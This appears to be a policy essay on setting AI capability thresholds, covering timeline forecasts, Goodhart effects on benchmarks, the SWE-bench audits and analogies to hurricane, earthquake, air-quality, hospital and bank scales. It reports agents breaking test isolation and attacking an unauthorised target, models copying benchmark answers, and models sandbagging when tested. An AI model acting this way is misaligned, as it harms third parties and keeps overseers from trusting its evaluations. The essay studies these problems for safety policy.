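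This definition allows substitution, because it doesn't matter how the AI does the work. OpenAI asked its researchers a weaker version of the same question and reports that the median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. An automated coder would justify giving up all the engineers. People's survey answers may also differ from their real decisions.

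The model originally used METR's time horizon to estimate when the coder would arrive. A forecaster chose the horizon that such a system would need and estimated how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would produce it. The forecaster could add more effective compute to that estimate to allow for parts of the job that the horizon does not measure.

The required time horizon is largely a judgement. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, cut the horizon he requires at 80% success from three years of human work to one. If horizons double every four months, that change brings the forecast date forward by about six months. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

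If the 80% time horizon doubled every four months, it would reach one year in September 2029, not by mid-2028. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over one hour in February 2026, and METR counts one year as about 2,000 hours. Growth from that level to one year would take about 10.8 doublings, or 43 months. Reaching one year by mid-2028 would require a doubling about every 2.6 months on average.

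The project argues that if AI ever becomes able to complete tasks of any length, its horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially, because that horizon would be infinite and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. A commenter objected that this argument is about how horizon relates to ability, and gives no reason to expect ability itself to improve sooner. The objection is sound where the infinite-horizon argument is the only reason for an earlier date, but automated research is a separate reason to expect faster progress.

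By August the project preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that uplift was 2 at the time, that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, and that uplift minus one would double every five months. Uplift minus one would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

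Uplift has the advantage of reflecting all the relevant skills working together. But Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, pointed out that sound judgement and alignment might limit it. The uplift trend will slow if these have to improve alongside technical skill but improve more slowly. This would be an all-of condition, in which the date depends on the last requirement to be met.

### The November revision

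The project changed its forecasts sharply after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, close to an earlier estimate of 1.6 based on METR's figures. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of the project's model had put the probability of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

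All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. AI roughly reaches that level when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

They reached these forecasts by several methods.

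| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste (the ability to choose promising experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on the share of research tasks that AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research speed per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
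| Keep only runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November | February 2027 |

The last method gives an earlier date because it also models how automation speeds up later research. Its date is later when the forecasters also require a speedup of 1.2 in May, because growth is slower in the remaining runs.

The methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because they share data and assumptions. Several rely on Anthropic's records or the opinions of its staff, and the biggest reason for the revision was METR's heavily redacted report. An error in METR's estimate could change more than one row of the table.

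In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. He notes that many people treat research taste as the main limit. If taste is the last requirement to be met, the forecast should depend on its trend, but taste is among the hardest skills to measure.

The project's assessment of its own *AI 2027* scenario, a detailed story of rapid AI progress, depends heavily on the measure used. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. In November, however, they and their colleagues found that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings could be right, but a milestone that needs all the measured skills could not be reached until the slowest one had developed far enough.

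### Panels with separate questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) instead reports a panel's separate forecasts for AGI, METR's time horizon and AI's overall effect on society. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) in 2047.

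These dates are so late partly because the panel's definition required AGI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Slow progress in one occupation could delay it for years. A model might well cause a loss of control before it excelled at both law and accounting, so the panel's dates are a poor guide to when loss-of-control safeguards are needed.

Separate forecasts are easier to check. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits ten qualitative predictions made in January. One was that no AI could get a paper into a top mathematics journal during the year. The forecaster at first thought that AI had already disproved this, but found the case more ambiguous on closer examination. Scoring each prediction shows which skills arrived early, but not how likely the missing ones are to arrive together.

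Forecasters can answer that by making the second question conditional on the first. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) did this for AI research. It describes 80% reliability on month-long tasks as unlikely by the start of 2028, and full automation of AI research as unlikely by then even if models reach that reliability. If the first step had a 30% chance and the second a 20% chance given the first, the combined probability would be 6%. The 20% already accounts for any correlation between the steps, so forecasters don't need to estimate it separately.

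### When a single trend is too early or too late

If the headline number tracks one of the required capabilities, and its trend and threshold are right, a forecast based on it can be too early but not too late, because a route opens only once all its requirements have arrived. In the three-capability example, a forecaster who followed only the first capability would predict danger at year 1. If the arrival dates are independent, the median date for a complete route is year 2.7. Even a forecaster who followed the third capability, whose median date is year 2.5, would be slightly early, because one of the others sometimes arrives last.

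In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that the length of tasks agents complete with 80% success in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend implied. If a route to loss of control requires reliability and judgement that real work demands but benchmarks don't measure, extrapolating from benchmarks will predict the danger too early.

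Forecasts predict a danger too late when growth speeds up, when another capability substitutes for the one the forecaster was tracking, or when the danger can arise by a route that doesn't need that capability. Growth sped up in 2026, a year for which the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to thezvi. Forecasts based on public models can be even later, because companies use stronger models internally before release.

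A forecast that predicts the danger too early leads a developer to prepare sooner than necessary, while one that predicts it too late may leave too little time for any preparation. This gives developers a good reason to use a headline trend to decide when to start preparing, even if they use a more detailed rule to decide when to halt development.

### Combinations that separate tests overlook

Small improvements in several skills can together greatly increase danger. Suppose a route to loss of control has three steps, and a model's chance of success at each rises from 50% to 80%. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing all three rises from 12.5% to 51%. A framework that triggers safeguards only when a model reaches 90% on a single step would not trigger them here, even though the chance of completing the route has quadrupled.

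Most developers set thresholds for one area at a time, though Google DeepMind defines each of its levels as a set of capabilities. Stix and colleagues found no agreed way to handle combinations of capabilities, and their playbook leaves "capability composition" and thresholds out of scope. Its focus on access and permissions avoids the problem, since removing a model's network access can block a route to loss of control even if no one knows which capabilities that route requires.

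Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed their eight properties separately and left the combined effect to later work because modelling it is methodologically difficult. They also warn that evidence on loss of control may look less mature than evidence on risks with simpler causes, even when the danger is comparable, and ask regulators to adjust their expectations.

Regulators should make this adjustment carefully, because a lower standard of evidence also brings more false alarms. A better response is to test whole routes. Evaluators could give several agents realistic tools and a monitored network, and measure how often they complete the route. This would account for correlation and substitution without estimating either separately.

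### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents combined skill, coordination and propensity. Many of the agents worked together, although the test was supposed to keep them isolated, and they attacked a target nobody had authorised.

OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold came closest to describing this danger, but it covered only cybersecurity skill. The threshold had already been triggered at the High level, but that level required safeguards only before deployment, and the break-in happened during a test. A more sensitive cybersecurity score would not have changed when that level required safeguards.

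The time horizon would have been no better, because it measures neither coordination between agents nor whether a model will stay within its instructions. A composite index has the same limits unless its benchmarks cover both. None of the developers' thresholds compared earlier mentions coordination between agents.

Coordination can make up for limited individual skill. If each agent has a 1% chance of finding a way into a system, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred independent agents will succeed. Copies of a model often make the same mistakes, which lowers this figure, but agents that share discoveries can raise it by building on each other's work. Chin calls such risks multi-agent, meaning that nobody can trace the harm to a single agent, and recommends mapping how agents interact.

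A rule that required skill, coordination and propensity together would have described the danger more accurately than any single threshold. But it would probably have triggered too late, because the clearest evidence of the propensity was the break-in. A developer can instead assume the propensity, as is already implicit in most capability triggers, and require containment whenever skilled agents could communicate with each other. That requirement would have applied before the test began.

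OpenAI responded partly by moving staff. The working time it recorded for safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and grew faster after the incident. Tests of whole routes still carry the risk that the break-in exposed. Evaluators must give agents enough freedom to show what they can do together, so a flaw in the containment can turn the test into a real attack.

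## What happens to a metric once safeguards depend on it

Even a test that measures the right capability can become unreliable once its result has burdensome consequences. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually shorten Goodhart's law to the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

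### Four ways a measure breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure comes from measurement error. A model's score is its true capability plus some error, so anyone who selects models by score also selects for error. Suppose a developer tests five equally capable versions of a model on an index whose errors have a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the highest score will be 3.5 points too high and the lowest 3.5 points too low. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, 3.5 points is about three months of progress. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to theoretical problems about intelligent agents, considers this the easiest mechanism to overcome, because a statistician can estimate the error and correct for it. But to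 make that correction, the evaluator would have to know how many versions the developer tested.

The correction is also much harder if errors are occasionally enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when errors follow a bell curve. But if extreme errors are more common than extreme true values, a higher score can predict a lower true value among the top scores. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to over 270 hours depending on how METR scored cheating, which suggests that capability tests can produce very large errors.

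Extremal failure occurs when scores leave the range in which researchers studied the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. METR's curve relating success to task length is based on tasks of up to 30 hours in the January suite, and it may not hold for tasks of 300 hours. *Embedded Agency* describes this failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure because the change can be abrupt.

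Causal failure occurs when someone changes the score without changing what made it informative. Programming scores may predict skill at evading oversight because general ability improves both. If a developer drills a model on programming exercises, its score will rise but its skill at evasion may not, so a trigger based on programming could fire too early. A trigger based on hacking scores could fire too late, or not at all, if a developer lowers the score by leaving hacking material out of training, because the model might still work out attacks from its general knowledge of software.

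Adversarial failure involves another party with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. A developer facing a burdensome safeguard is one such party, and the model may be another. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the models in its experiments as too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately. Some recent models can tell when they are being tested, and some have scored below their ability when a high score would have led to restrictions, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

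### Pressure in both directions

Developers normally want high scores. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to achieve longer time horizons, and that Wall Street investors study METR's chart for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or fading. If the same score also triggers a costly safeguard, the developer has a reason to want it low, as a bank does when a higher risk figure means it must hold more capital. Both pressures applied to SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Developers quoted it when they released models, and OpenAI describes tracking the same capabilities as an important part of its Preparedness Framework.

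The two pressures partly offset each other. Let c be the threshold, s the model's true score, K the cost of the safeguards and v the sales value of one point. A developer that reports a score just below c saves K but gives up about v(s − c) in sales. Understating the score therefore pays when

s < c + K/v.

If each point of the reported score is worth $20 million to a developer and the safeguards cost $200 million, the developer gains by understating any score up to 10 points above the threshold. At the recent growth rate of the Epoch index, this could delay the trigger by more than eight months. If crossing the threshold requires only $10 million of extra testing, the developer gains only by understating scores up to half a point above it. Fines or the risk of discovery would narrow both ranges.

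Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, argues that a metric causes fewer problems when it sets a fixed standard than when people try to maximise it. A trigger has this advantage, because a developer far below the threshold has nothing to gain from a lower score. But Manheim also relays a warning that people treat limits as targets, such as the maximum working hours of airline crews. A developer might likewise aim for the strongest model that stays just under a threshold. The harm would come from measurement error, because some models that score just below the threshold will belong above it.

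### Choices that move a score

A developer doesn't need to falsify anything to change a score.

| Choice | To raise the score | To lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Tune the prompts and tools for the test | Use default settings |
| Test budget | Allow many attempts and plenty of computing time | Allow one short attempt |
| Version | Test the strongest internal model | Test an earlier version, or one that refuses dangerous requests |
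| Timing | Test after all training has finished | Test early, or release improvements in small steps |
| Definition of a pass | Accept shortcuts and partial solutions | Count every disputed run as a failure |

All of these choices can be defensible. For example, default settings reflect ordinary use, and fewer attempts cost less. But a capability is what a model can do at its best, so most of the choices that raise the score are right for a safety test, and a regulator wants them as well as the company's marketing staff.

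The number of attempts allowed and the version of the model tested can greatly change a score. A model that solves 30% of tasks on the first attempt would solve 76% within four attempts if the attempts were independent. A version that refuses dangerous requests might score close to zero on a hacking test, although someone who got around the refusals could still use its hacking skill.

Timing matters most when a rule compares each model with the previous one. Suppose developers must fully test any model that is at least 5 points better than its predecessor. Three successive releases, each 4 points better than the last, would add 12 points, or about ten months of progress, without a full test. The rule should compare each model with the last fully tested model.

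*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes the hardware CAIS used, because hardware may affect programming scores. CAIS also found and fixed faults in its testing software, and checked its setup by reproducing the results that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. A regulator could require any score that decides a safeguard to be documented well enough for an outsider to follow the description and get a similar number.

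### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks come from real problems in open-source Python projects. A model must change the code without seeing the tests used to grade its work. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the slowdown came from limits in the models or flaws in the tasks.

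At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), which make up 16% of the benchmark. Some tests required details that the task description didn't mention, such as a particular name for a new function. Others checked for fixes to problems that the description left out. A model that solved every task except these 82 would score about 84%, only 3 points above the record.

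Models had nevertheless solved some of the faulty tasks, apparently with help from memory. GPT-5.2 passed 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points, which is slightly more than the best score had improved over the previous six months. In its written reasoning on one task, the model used the software's release notes to identify a setting that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then probed models from three developers, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. In February, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

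The recommendation lasted less than five months. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents supervised by researchers had found faults in 27.4% of the tasks, and human engineers had found them in 34.1%. An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable as written.

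Some of the broken tasks were too easy because their tests let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers identified this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. By either count, roughly another quarter of the tasks were unfairly hard, so a model working only from the descriptions should have struggled to score above 77%, but the record was 80.3%.

Looking up answers is one likely reason. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog and so a weaker source, reports a more detailed analysis by Cursor, a maker of programming tools. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the solution in 63% of its successes, which accounted for about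 55 points of its 87.1% score. When Cursor sealed the project histories and restricted internet access, the score fell by only about 14 points, to 73.0%, so the model could apparently have solved roughly three-quarters of the looked-up problems itself.

Memorised and copied answers raise the score and would cause false alarms, while unfair tests lower it and would make the trigger miss real capabilities. These errors can also cancel out, leaving a believable total even though many individual tasks are scored wrongly.

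The choice of what to audit can introduce bias. OpenAI's first audit covered tasks that o3 often failed, so it was well suited to finding tests that were too strict but not ones that were too lenient. A developer that wanted a low score could instead audit only the tasks its model passed.

Practice on similar tasks is harder to detect than memorised answers, because the model may never have seen the test. Developers can train models on large numbers of the kind of checkable tasks that benchmarks tend to use. This training is a problem for a trigger only if it improves the benchmark score more than the model's other work.

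### One metric or many

A rule that uses several metrics might be harder to game, because distorting one of them would matter less. Manheim supports using several metrics in general, since measuring only part of a goal draws effort away from the rest. But he warns that extra metrics help little if people can exploit them all in the same way, as when students can cheat on every exam.

For a trigger, the effect depends on how the rule combines the scores. Suppose a developer wants to hide that its model exceeds three thresholds. It has to lower all three scores under an any-of rule, but only one under an all-of rule. Suppose the developer has a 10% chance of getting away with a falsely low score when an outside reviewer concentrates on one test, and a 40% chance on each test when the reviewer divides the same effort among three. The table shows how likely the developer is to avoid the safeguards.

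| Situation | Any-of rule | All-of rule |
|---|---|---|
| One metric, full scrutiny | 10% | 10% |
| Three metrics, full scrutiny of each | 0.1% | 27% |
| Three metrics, divided scrutiny | 6% | 78% |
| Three metrics, divided scrutiny, and one trick works on all | 40% | 40% |

In this example, three metrics are harder to game than one only if exceeding any one threshold triggers the safeguards and the developer needs a different trick for each test. The advantage also disappears if the model exceeds just one threshold, because the developer then has to hide only one score and has a 40% chance of succeeding if the reviewer's effort is divided across the tests. Still, a single metric that measured some other capability would not have triggered safeguards for that model at all.

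Using several metrics also gives a developer more room to choose which result to emphasize. It can advertise a high programming score while arguing in a safety report that a lower score on another test is the relevant one. Manheim sees some merit in choosing metrics after the results are in, because nobody can prepare for an unknown measure. To prevent abuse, he suggests choosing only from a list fixed beforehand and leaving the choice to an uninvolved third party.

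Apollo Research, which favours many small tripwires, wants outsiders to be able to verify them and proposes that standards bodies eventually agree on a common list. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, lead this work until then. A common list would make it harder for developers to pick their own tests, but the companies that have to meet the thresholds would heavily influence the first version.

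### Private and rotating tests

After its audits, OpenAI called for more privately written tasks and cited GDPval as an example. Professionals write that benchmark's tasks, and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole. This costs more than automatic scoring but leaves fewer opportunities to memorise answers or exploit a scoring program.

Keeping tests private also hides their mistakes. Independent engineers could find faults in SWE-bench Pro because they could read its public tasks. A regulator that relied on private tests would need a second team with permission to inspect them. That team should include people, because OpenAI's agents found fewer than half as many lenient tests as its human engineers did.

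Manheim expects people to work out what a secret metric contains as they see more results, and suggests using it once and then replacing it, as schools do with exams. A regulator may still find secrecy hard to defend, because public authorities have a greater duty to be fair and a company could reasonably object to a halt based on a test it cannot examine. Randomising the weights of different tests would make gaming less rewarding but would raise a similar objection.

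METR has tried replacing its tests, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the January suite as nearly too easy for the best models. When METR released another suite in November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

New tests also make it harder to compare results over time. METR did not rerun pre-2023 models on the January suite, so it had to combine old and new estimates to calculate the long-run trend. The doubling time stayed at 196 days, though the old and combined trends share their earliest data points. A stable trend is not enough for a trigger set at a fixed level, so evaluators should run both the old and new tests on the same recent models and convert the threshold before anyone knows how the next model will score. Otherwise that model's developer could argue for whichever conversion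 lets it pass.

### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators with deep access can check choices that a published score doesn't show, such as how many versions the developer tested and how hard it tried to bring out their abilities. METR's review at Anthropic found substantial acceleration that, according to thezvi, its team had not expected. However, redactions kept outsiders from checking much of the evidence.

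Access to staff and records may not be enough if a model behaves differently during tests. Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that evaluators need "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. This could help them detect a model that is deliberately underperforming, although a method that catches one such model may miss another. Evaluators also have a reason to soften their criticism if a developer can refuse to invite them back. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure.

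### Separate metrics for safety and sales

A company could also keep the metric that triggers safeguards separate from the ones it advertises. Competition for customers would then give it no reason to train models for the safety test. No developer appears to have tried this systematically.

Separation has a serious drawback, because it removes the sales value that discourages a developer from understating a score. In the earlier formula, v falls to zero, so a developer gains from understating the score no matter how far the model is above the threshold. Tests of skills that customers don't want, such as evading monitoring, already have this problem.

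A separate safety metric is therefore best left to an evaluator that the developer doesn't control. Where developers still run their own tests, the threshold could apply to the highest score a developer reports anywhere, including advertisements and investor documents. A developer could then no longer show customers a carefully tuned result and regulators a lower one. It might respond by not reporting its best results, so the rule would also have to cover internally recorded scores, and inspectors would need access to those records.

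## Single-number hazard scales in other fields

Weather forecasters, seismologists, hospital doctors and bank regulators have long used single numbers to decide when to act. They have been able to check those numbers against many disasters, and several of the numbers have changed as a result.

### Hurricane categories

Herbert Saffir, an engineer, and Robert Simpson, who directed the US National Hurricane Center, developed the scale behind hurricane categories. According to the center's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale*, categories run from 1 to 5 and depend only on a storm's maximum sustained wind speed. They don't account for storm surge (seawater that a storm pushes ashore), flooding from rain, or tornadoes.

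*Continental United States direct Atlantic tropical cyclone fatalities* attributes about 80% of direct deaths from these storms between 1963 and 2024 to water, including 36% to freshwater flooding and 33% to storm surge.

A hurricane's category is a poor guide to its storm surge and rainfall. Surge depends partly on the shape of the coast, the depth of the water and the storm's direction and speed. The National Hurricane Center (2012) explains that a hurricane hitting Florida's Gulf coast would cause a much greater surge than an identical one hitting its Atlantic coast. Hurricane Ike struck Texas in 2008 as a Category 2 storm with a surge of about 20 feet, while Hurricane Charley, a small Category 4 storm, brought only about 7 feet to Florida in 2004. Rainfall at a given place depends on how fast the storm moves, not on its peak winds, according to FOX Weather's *Storm surge from hurricanes,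 tropical storms kills more in US than wind*. Hurricane Florence was a Category 1 storm when it came ashore in 2018, but it moved slowly and did about $24 billion in damage.

The original scale gave a typical surge for each category. In 2010 the National Weather Service kept the wind ranges but dropped the surge and flooding effects (NOAA, 2010). This made the category a more accurate description of wind, but it no longer included any information about the main causes of death. Surge forecasts stayed in the written advisories. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the Hurricane Center was considering a separate surge warning but would not decide for another two or three years. According to the American Meteorological Society, new surge maps were introduced in 2014 and the surge watch and warning in 2017.

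The Society of Environmental Journalists' *What New Data Reveal About How Hurricanes Kill* reports that storm surge has caused about one in ten direct deaths since 2013, down from nearly half between 1963 and 2012. The new warnings may have helped, but a few storms account for many of the deaths, so the share can change a lot by chance. Hurricane Ian alone caused 41 surge deaths in 2022, when the warnings were already in use. Total deaths have not fallen significantly over the long run, because rain now causes nearly 60% of them.

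### Earthquake magnitude and intensity

Seismologists use separate scales for the size of an earthquake and its effects at a particular place. Magnitude measures the source. It is based on the seismic moment M₀, which is the stiffness of the rock multiplied by the area of the fault that slipped and the distance it moved:

M = ⅔ (log₁₀ M₀ − 9.1).

If a fault 50 km long and 15 km deep slips two metres, the earthquake's magnitude is about 7. Each whole-number increase in magnitude corresponds to about 32 times as much energy.

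Intensity measures the shaking and damage at one location. The Modified Mercalli scale runs from I (felt by hardly anyone) to XII (total destruction). An earthquake has one magnitude but many intensities, because shaking depends on distance, depth and the local ground. In September 2010, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake west of Christchurch, New Zealand, killed nobody directly. A magnitude 6.2 earthquake the following February released about one twentieth of the energy, but it was shallow and close to the city, and 185 people died.

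A model's capability score is like a magnitude because it describes the source of the danger. Anthropic's misalignment threshold is closer to an intensity because it also accounts for how people use the model.

Magnitude scales have also failed to distinguish the largest earthquakes. Charles Richter's original 1935 scale used the movement of a particular kind of seismograph, and its readings stopped rising properly above about 7. Seismologists solved this by switching to seismic moment, a physical quantity without this ceiling. AI evaluators have a similar problem when models solve most of a test suite, but they have no underlying physical quantity to switch to.

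### The Air Quality Index

The US Air Quality Index (AQI) combines several pollutants into one number without averaging them. Officials convert each pollutant's concentration to a common scale and report the highest result. For a concentration C that falls between two official breakpoints, the score is

I = I₁ + (I₂ − I₁)(C − C₁)/(C₂ − C₁),

where C₁ and C₂ are the breakpoints and I₁ and I₂ are their scores. For example, fine particles between 9.1 and 35.4 micrograms per cubic metre score between 51 and 100. A concentration of 30 therefore scores 51 + 49 × 20.9/26.3, or 90.

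The table shows three hypothetical days.

| Pollutant | Smoky day | Hazy day | Ozone day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles | 154 | 90 | 10 |
| Ozone | 28 | 93 | 93 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Carbon monoxide | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| **Reported AQI** | **154** | **93** | **93** |

An AQI score of 50 or less counts as good, and a score from 151 to 200 counts as unhealthy. The AQI correctly rates the smoky day as unhealthy. An average would have rated it as good, because clean readings for four pollutants would have offset the high smoke reading.

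Critics object that the AQI leaves out combined exposure. The hazy day and the ozone day have the same AQI, although people on the hazy day also breathe far more particles. If each pollutant at these levels raised hospital admissions by 2%, and the effects added up, the hazy day would have about twice as many extra admissions as the ozone day. Canada's Air Quality Health Index addresses this by adding the estimated risks of ozone, fine particles and nitrogen dioxide.

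Reporting the highest score is the same as applying an any-of rule, because the highest score reaches 151 exactly when at least one pollutant's score does. A single number can therefore preserve separate thresholds if its designers convert each measurement to a scale on which equal scores mean roughly equal harm. For air pollution, they could base the conversion on health studies.

### Early warning scores in hospitals

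Hospital staff in the United Kingdom use the National Early Warning Score, now in its second version (NEWS2). The total includes up to three points for each of six vital signs and two more if the patient needs extra oxygen. NEWS2 also has a rule for a single extreme value.

The Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017) gives two points to a patient breathing 22 times a minute. An oxygen saturation of 95%, a systolic blood pressure of 105 and a pulse of 95 add one point each, for a total of five. None of these readings is extreme, but together they require an urgent assessment. A patient whose only abnormal reading is a pulse of 135 scores three.

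The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) and *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) set out what staff should do.

| Result | Risk | Monitoring | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 0 | Low | At least every 12 hours | Routine care |
| Total of 1–4 | Low | At least every 4–6 hours | Nurse decides whether to do more |
| 3 points for any one sign | Low to medium | At least hourly | Medical team reviews the patient and decides whether to escalate |
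| Total of 5–6 | Medium | At least hourly | Urgent assessment by staff trained in acute illness |
| Total of 7 or more | High | Continuous | Emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills |

In the first version, from 2012, three points for one sign led to the same response as a total of five. The doctors who designed the score worried that staff might overlook a dangerous reading if the total was low. They set the rule by consensus judgement, and researchers later tested it against hospital records.

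In *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important*, Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues examined 942,887 sets of vital signs from 45,678 hospital stays in Portsmouth. They checked whether the patient died, had a cardiac arrest or unexpectedly went to intensive care within 24 hours. A threshold of five on the total score alone would have triggered 220 calls to a doctor a day and caught 93.6% of these outcomes. Adding the single-value rule would have raised the calls to 307 a day and the share caught to 96.3%.

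The team concluded that 40% more work was too much for 3% more detections. The extra rule needed 87 calls a day to catch about 0.09 more outcomes, or nearly 1,000 calls per outcome, compared with 74 for calls based on the total. But it also cut the share of missed outcomes by about two-fifths, from 6.4% to 3.7%, which would be more than 30 patients a year in one hospital.

The rule's main fault was probably its cut-off. A patient with a total of five had about four times the risk of one with three points from a single sign. Jarvis and colleagues suggest more extreme cut-offs for single signs, perhaps where the risk matches that of a total of five. Alternatively, staff could check patients with one extreme sign more often, without automatically calling a doctor. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) cites the study and gives a single extreme value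 less weight than a total of five. It still treats a single extreme value as a reason for hourly monitoring and a review.

A larger comparison also favoured the total. Smith, Prytherch and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of the Ability of the Physiologic Components*, used more than two million sets of vital signs to test NEWS against 44 sets of criteria that call an emergency team when any one sign passes its limit. An alarm threshold of seven on the NEWS total caught 44.5% of adverse outcomes and raised no alarm for 97.4% of the observations that were not followed by one. Some single-value criteria caught more, up to 71.2%, but with more false alarms. For each of the 44 sets, some threshold on the NEWS total would have caught more adverse outcomes at the same false-alarm rate.

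Both studies used data from the same hospital, and the two teams overlapped. Some members had helped develop NEWS or had ties to the company whose software recorded the vital signs. Staff may also have noticed and treated patients with one alarming reading, which would have made those readings look less dangerous than they were.

The total works well because serious illness usually disturbs several vital signs at once. Researchers could check this in patients, but a similar pattern may not hold in AI models. Current guidance on sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, uses both the total and the scores for individual signs. According to Primary Care Notebook, a total of five or six normally means moderate risk, but it means high risk if any one sign has three points.

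Although early warning scores can be accurate, *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* notes that systematic reviews and randomised trials have found no clear clinical benefit from them. Staff may already know that a patient is getting worse, or may be unable to help. They may also tire of the alerts, which can exceed 35 per 100 patient-days according to *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2*.

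### Bank capital ratios

Of the five kinds of scale, bank capital rules are the closest to an AI trigger, because banks have money at stake in the result. A bank's capital is the part of its funding that can absorb losses, mostly its shareholders' money. Regulators use two ratios to compare capital with what the bank owns. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets, while the risk-weighted ratio first reduces the value of assets that the rules treat as safe.

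Suppose a bank has $3 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets, made up of $60 billion in government bonds, $30 billion in mortgages and $10 billion in business loans. With risk weights of 0%, 50% and 100% respectively, its risk-weighted assets are $25 billion. Its capital is 12% of risk-weighted assets, which looks comfortable, but its leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets, is only 3%. A loss of more than 3% on its total assets would make the bank insolvent.

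The international Basel rules began in 1988 with five risk weights and 30 pages. From the 1990s, regulators let banks use their own models to estimate some risks, and a large bank's calculations could eventually involve millions of estimates. In *The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech, Haldane and Madouros (2012) argued that the extra detail had made the rules worse at detecting weak banks.

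They tested this on about 100 of the world's largest banks, 37 of which had failed or needed government help in the financial crisis. Before the crisis, the risk-weighted ratios of the banks that later failed were not significantly different from those of the survivors. The failed banks' leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a difference significant at the 1% level.

The result reversed for about 8,500 mostly small American banks, 442 of which had failed since 2007. For these banks, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio was not a significant predictor. Haldane and Madouros suggested that small banks may be simple enough for risk weights to work, or that the leverage limit American banks already faced may have pushed them towards riskier assets. In the second case, the leverage ratio would have lost some of its value because regulators had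 relied on it, as Goodhart's law predicts.

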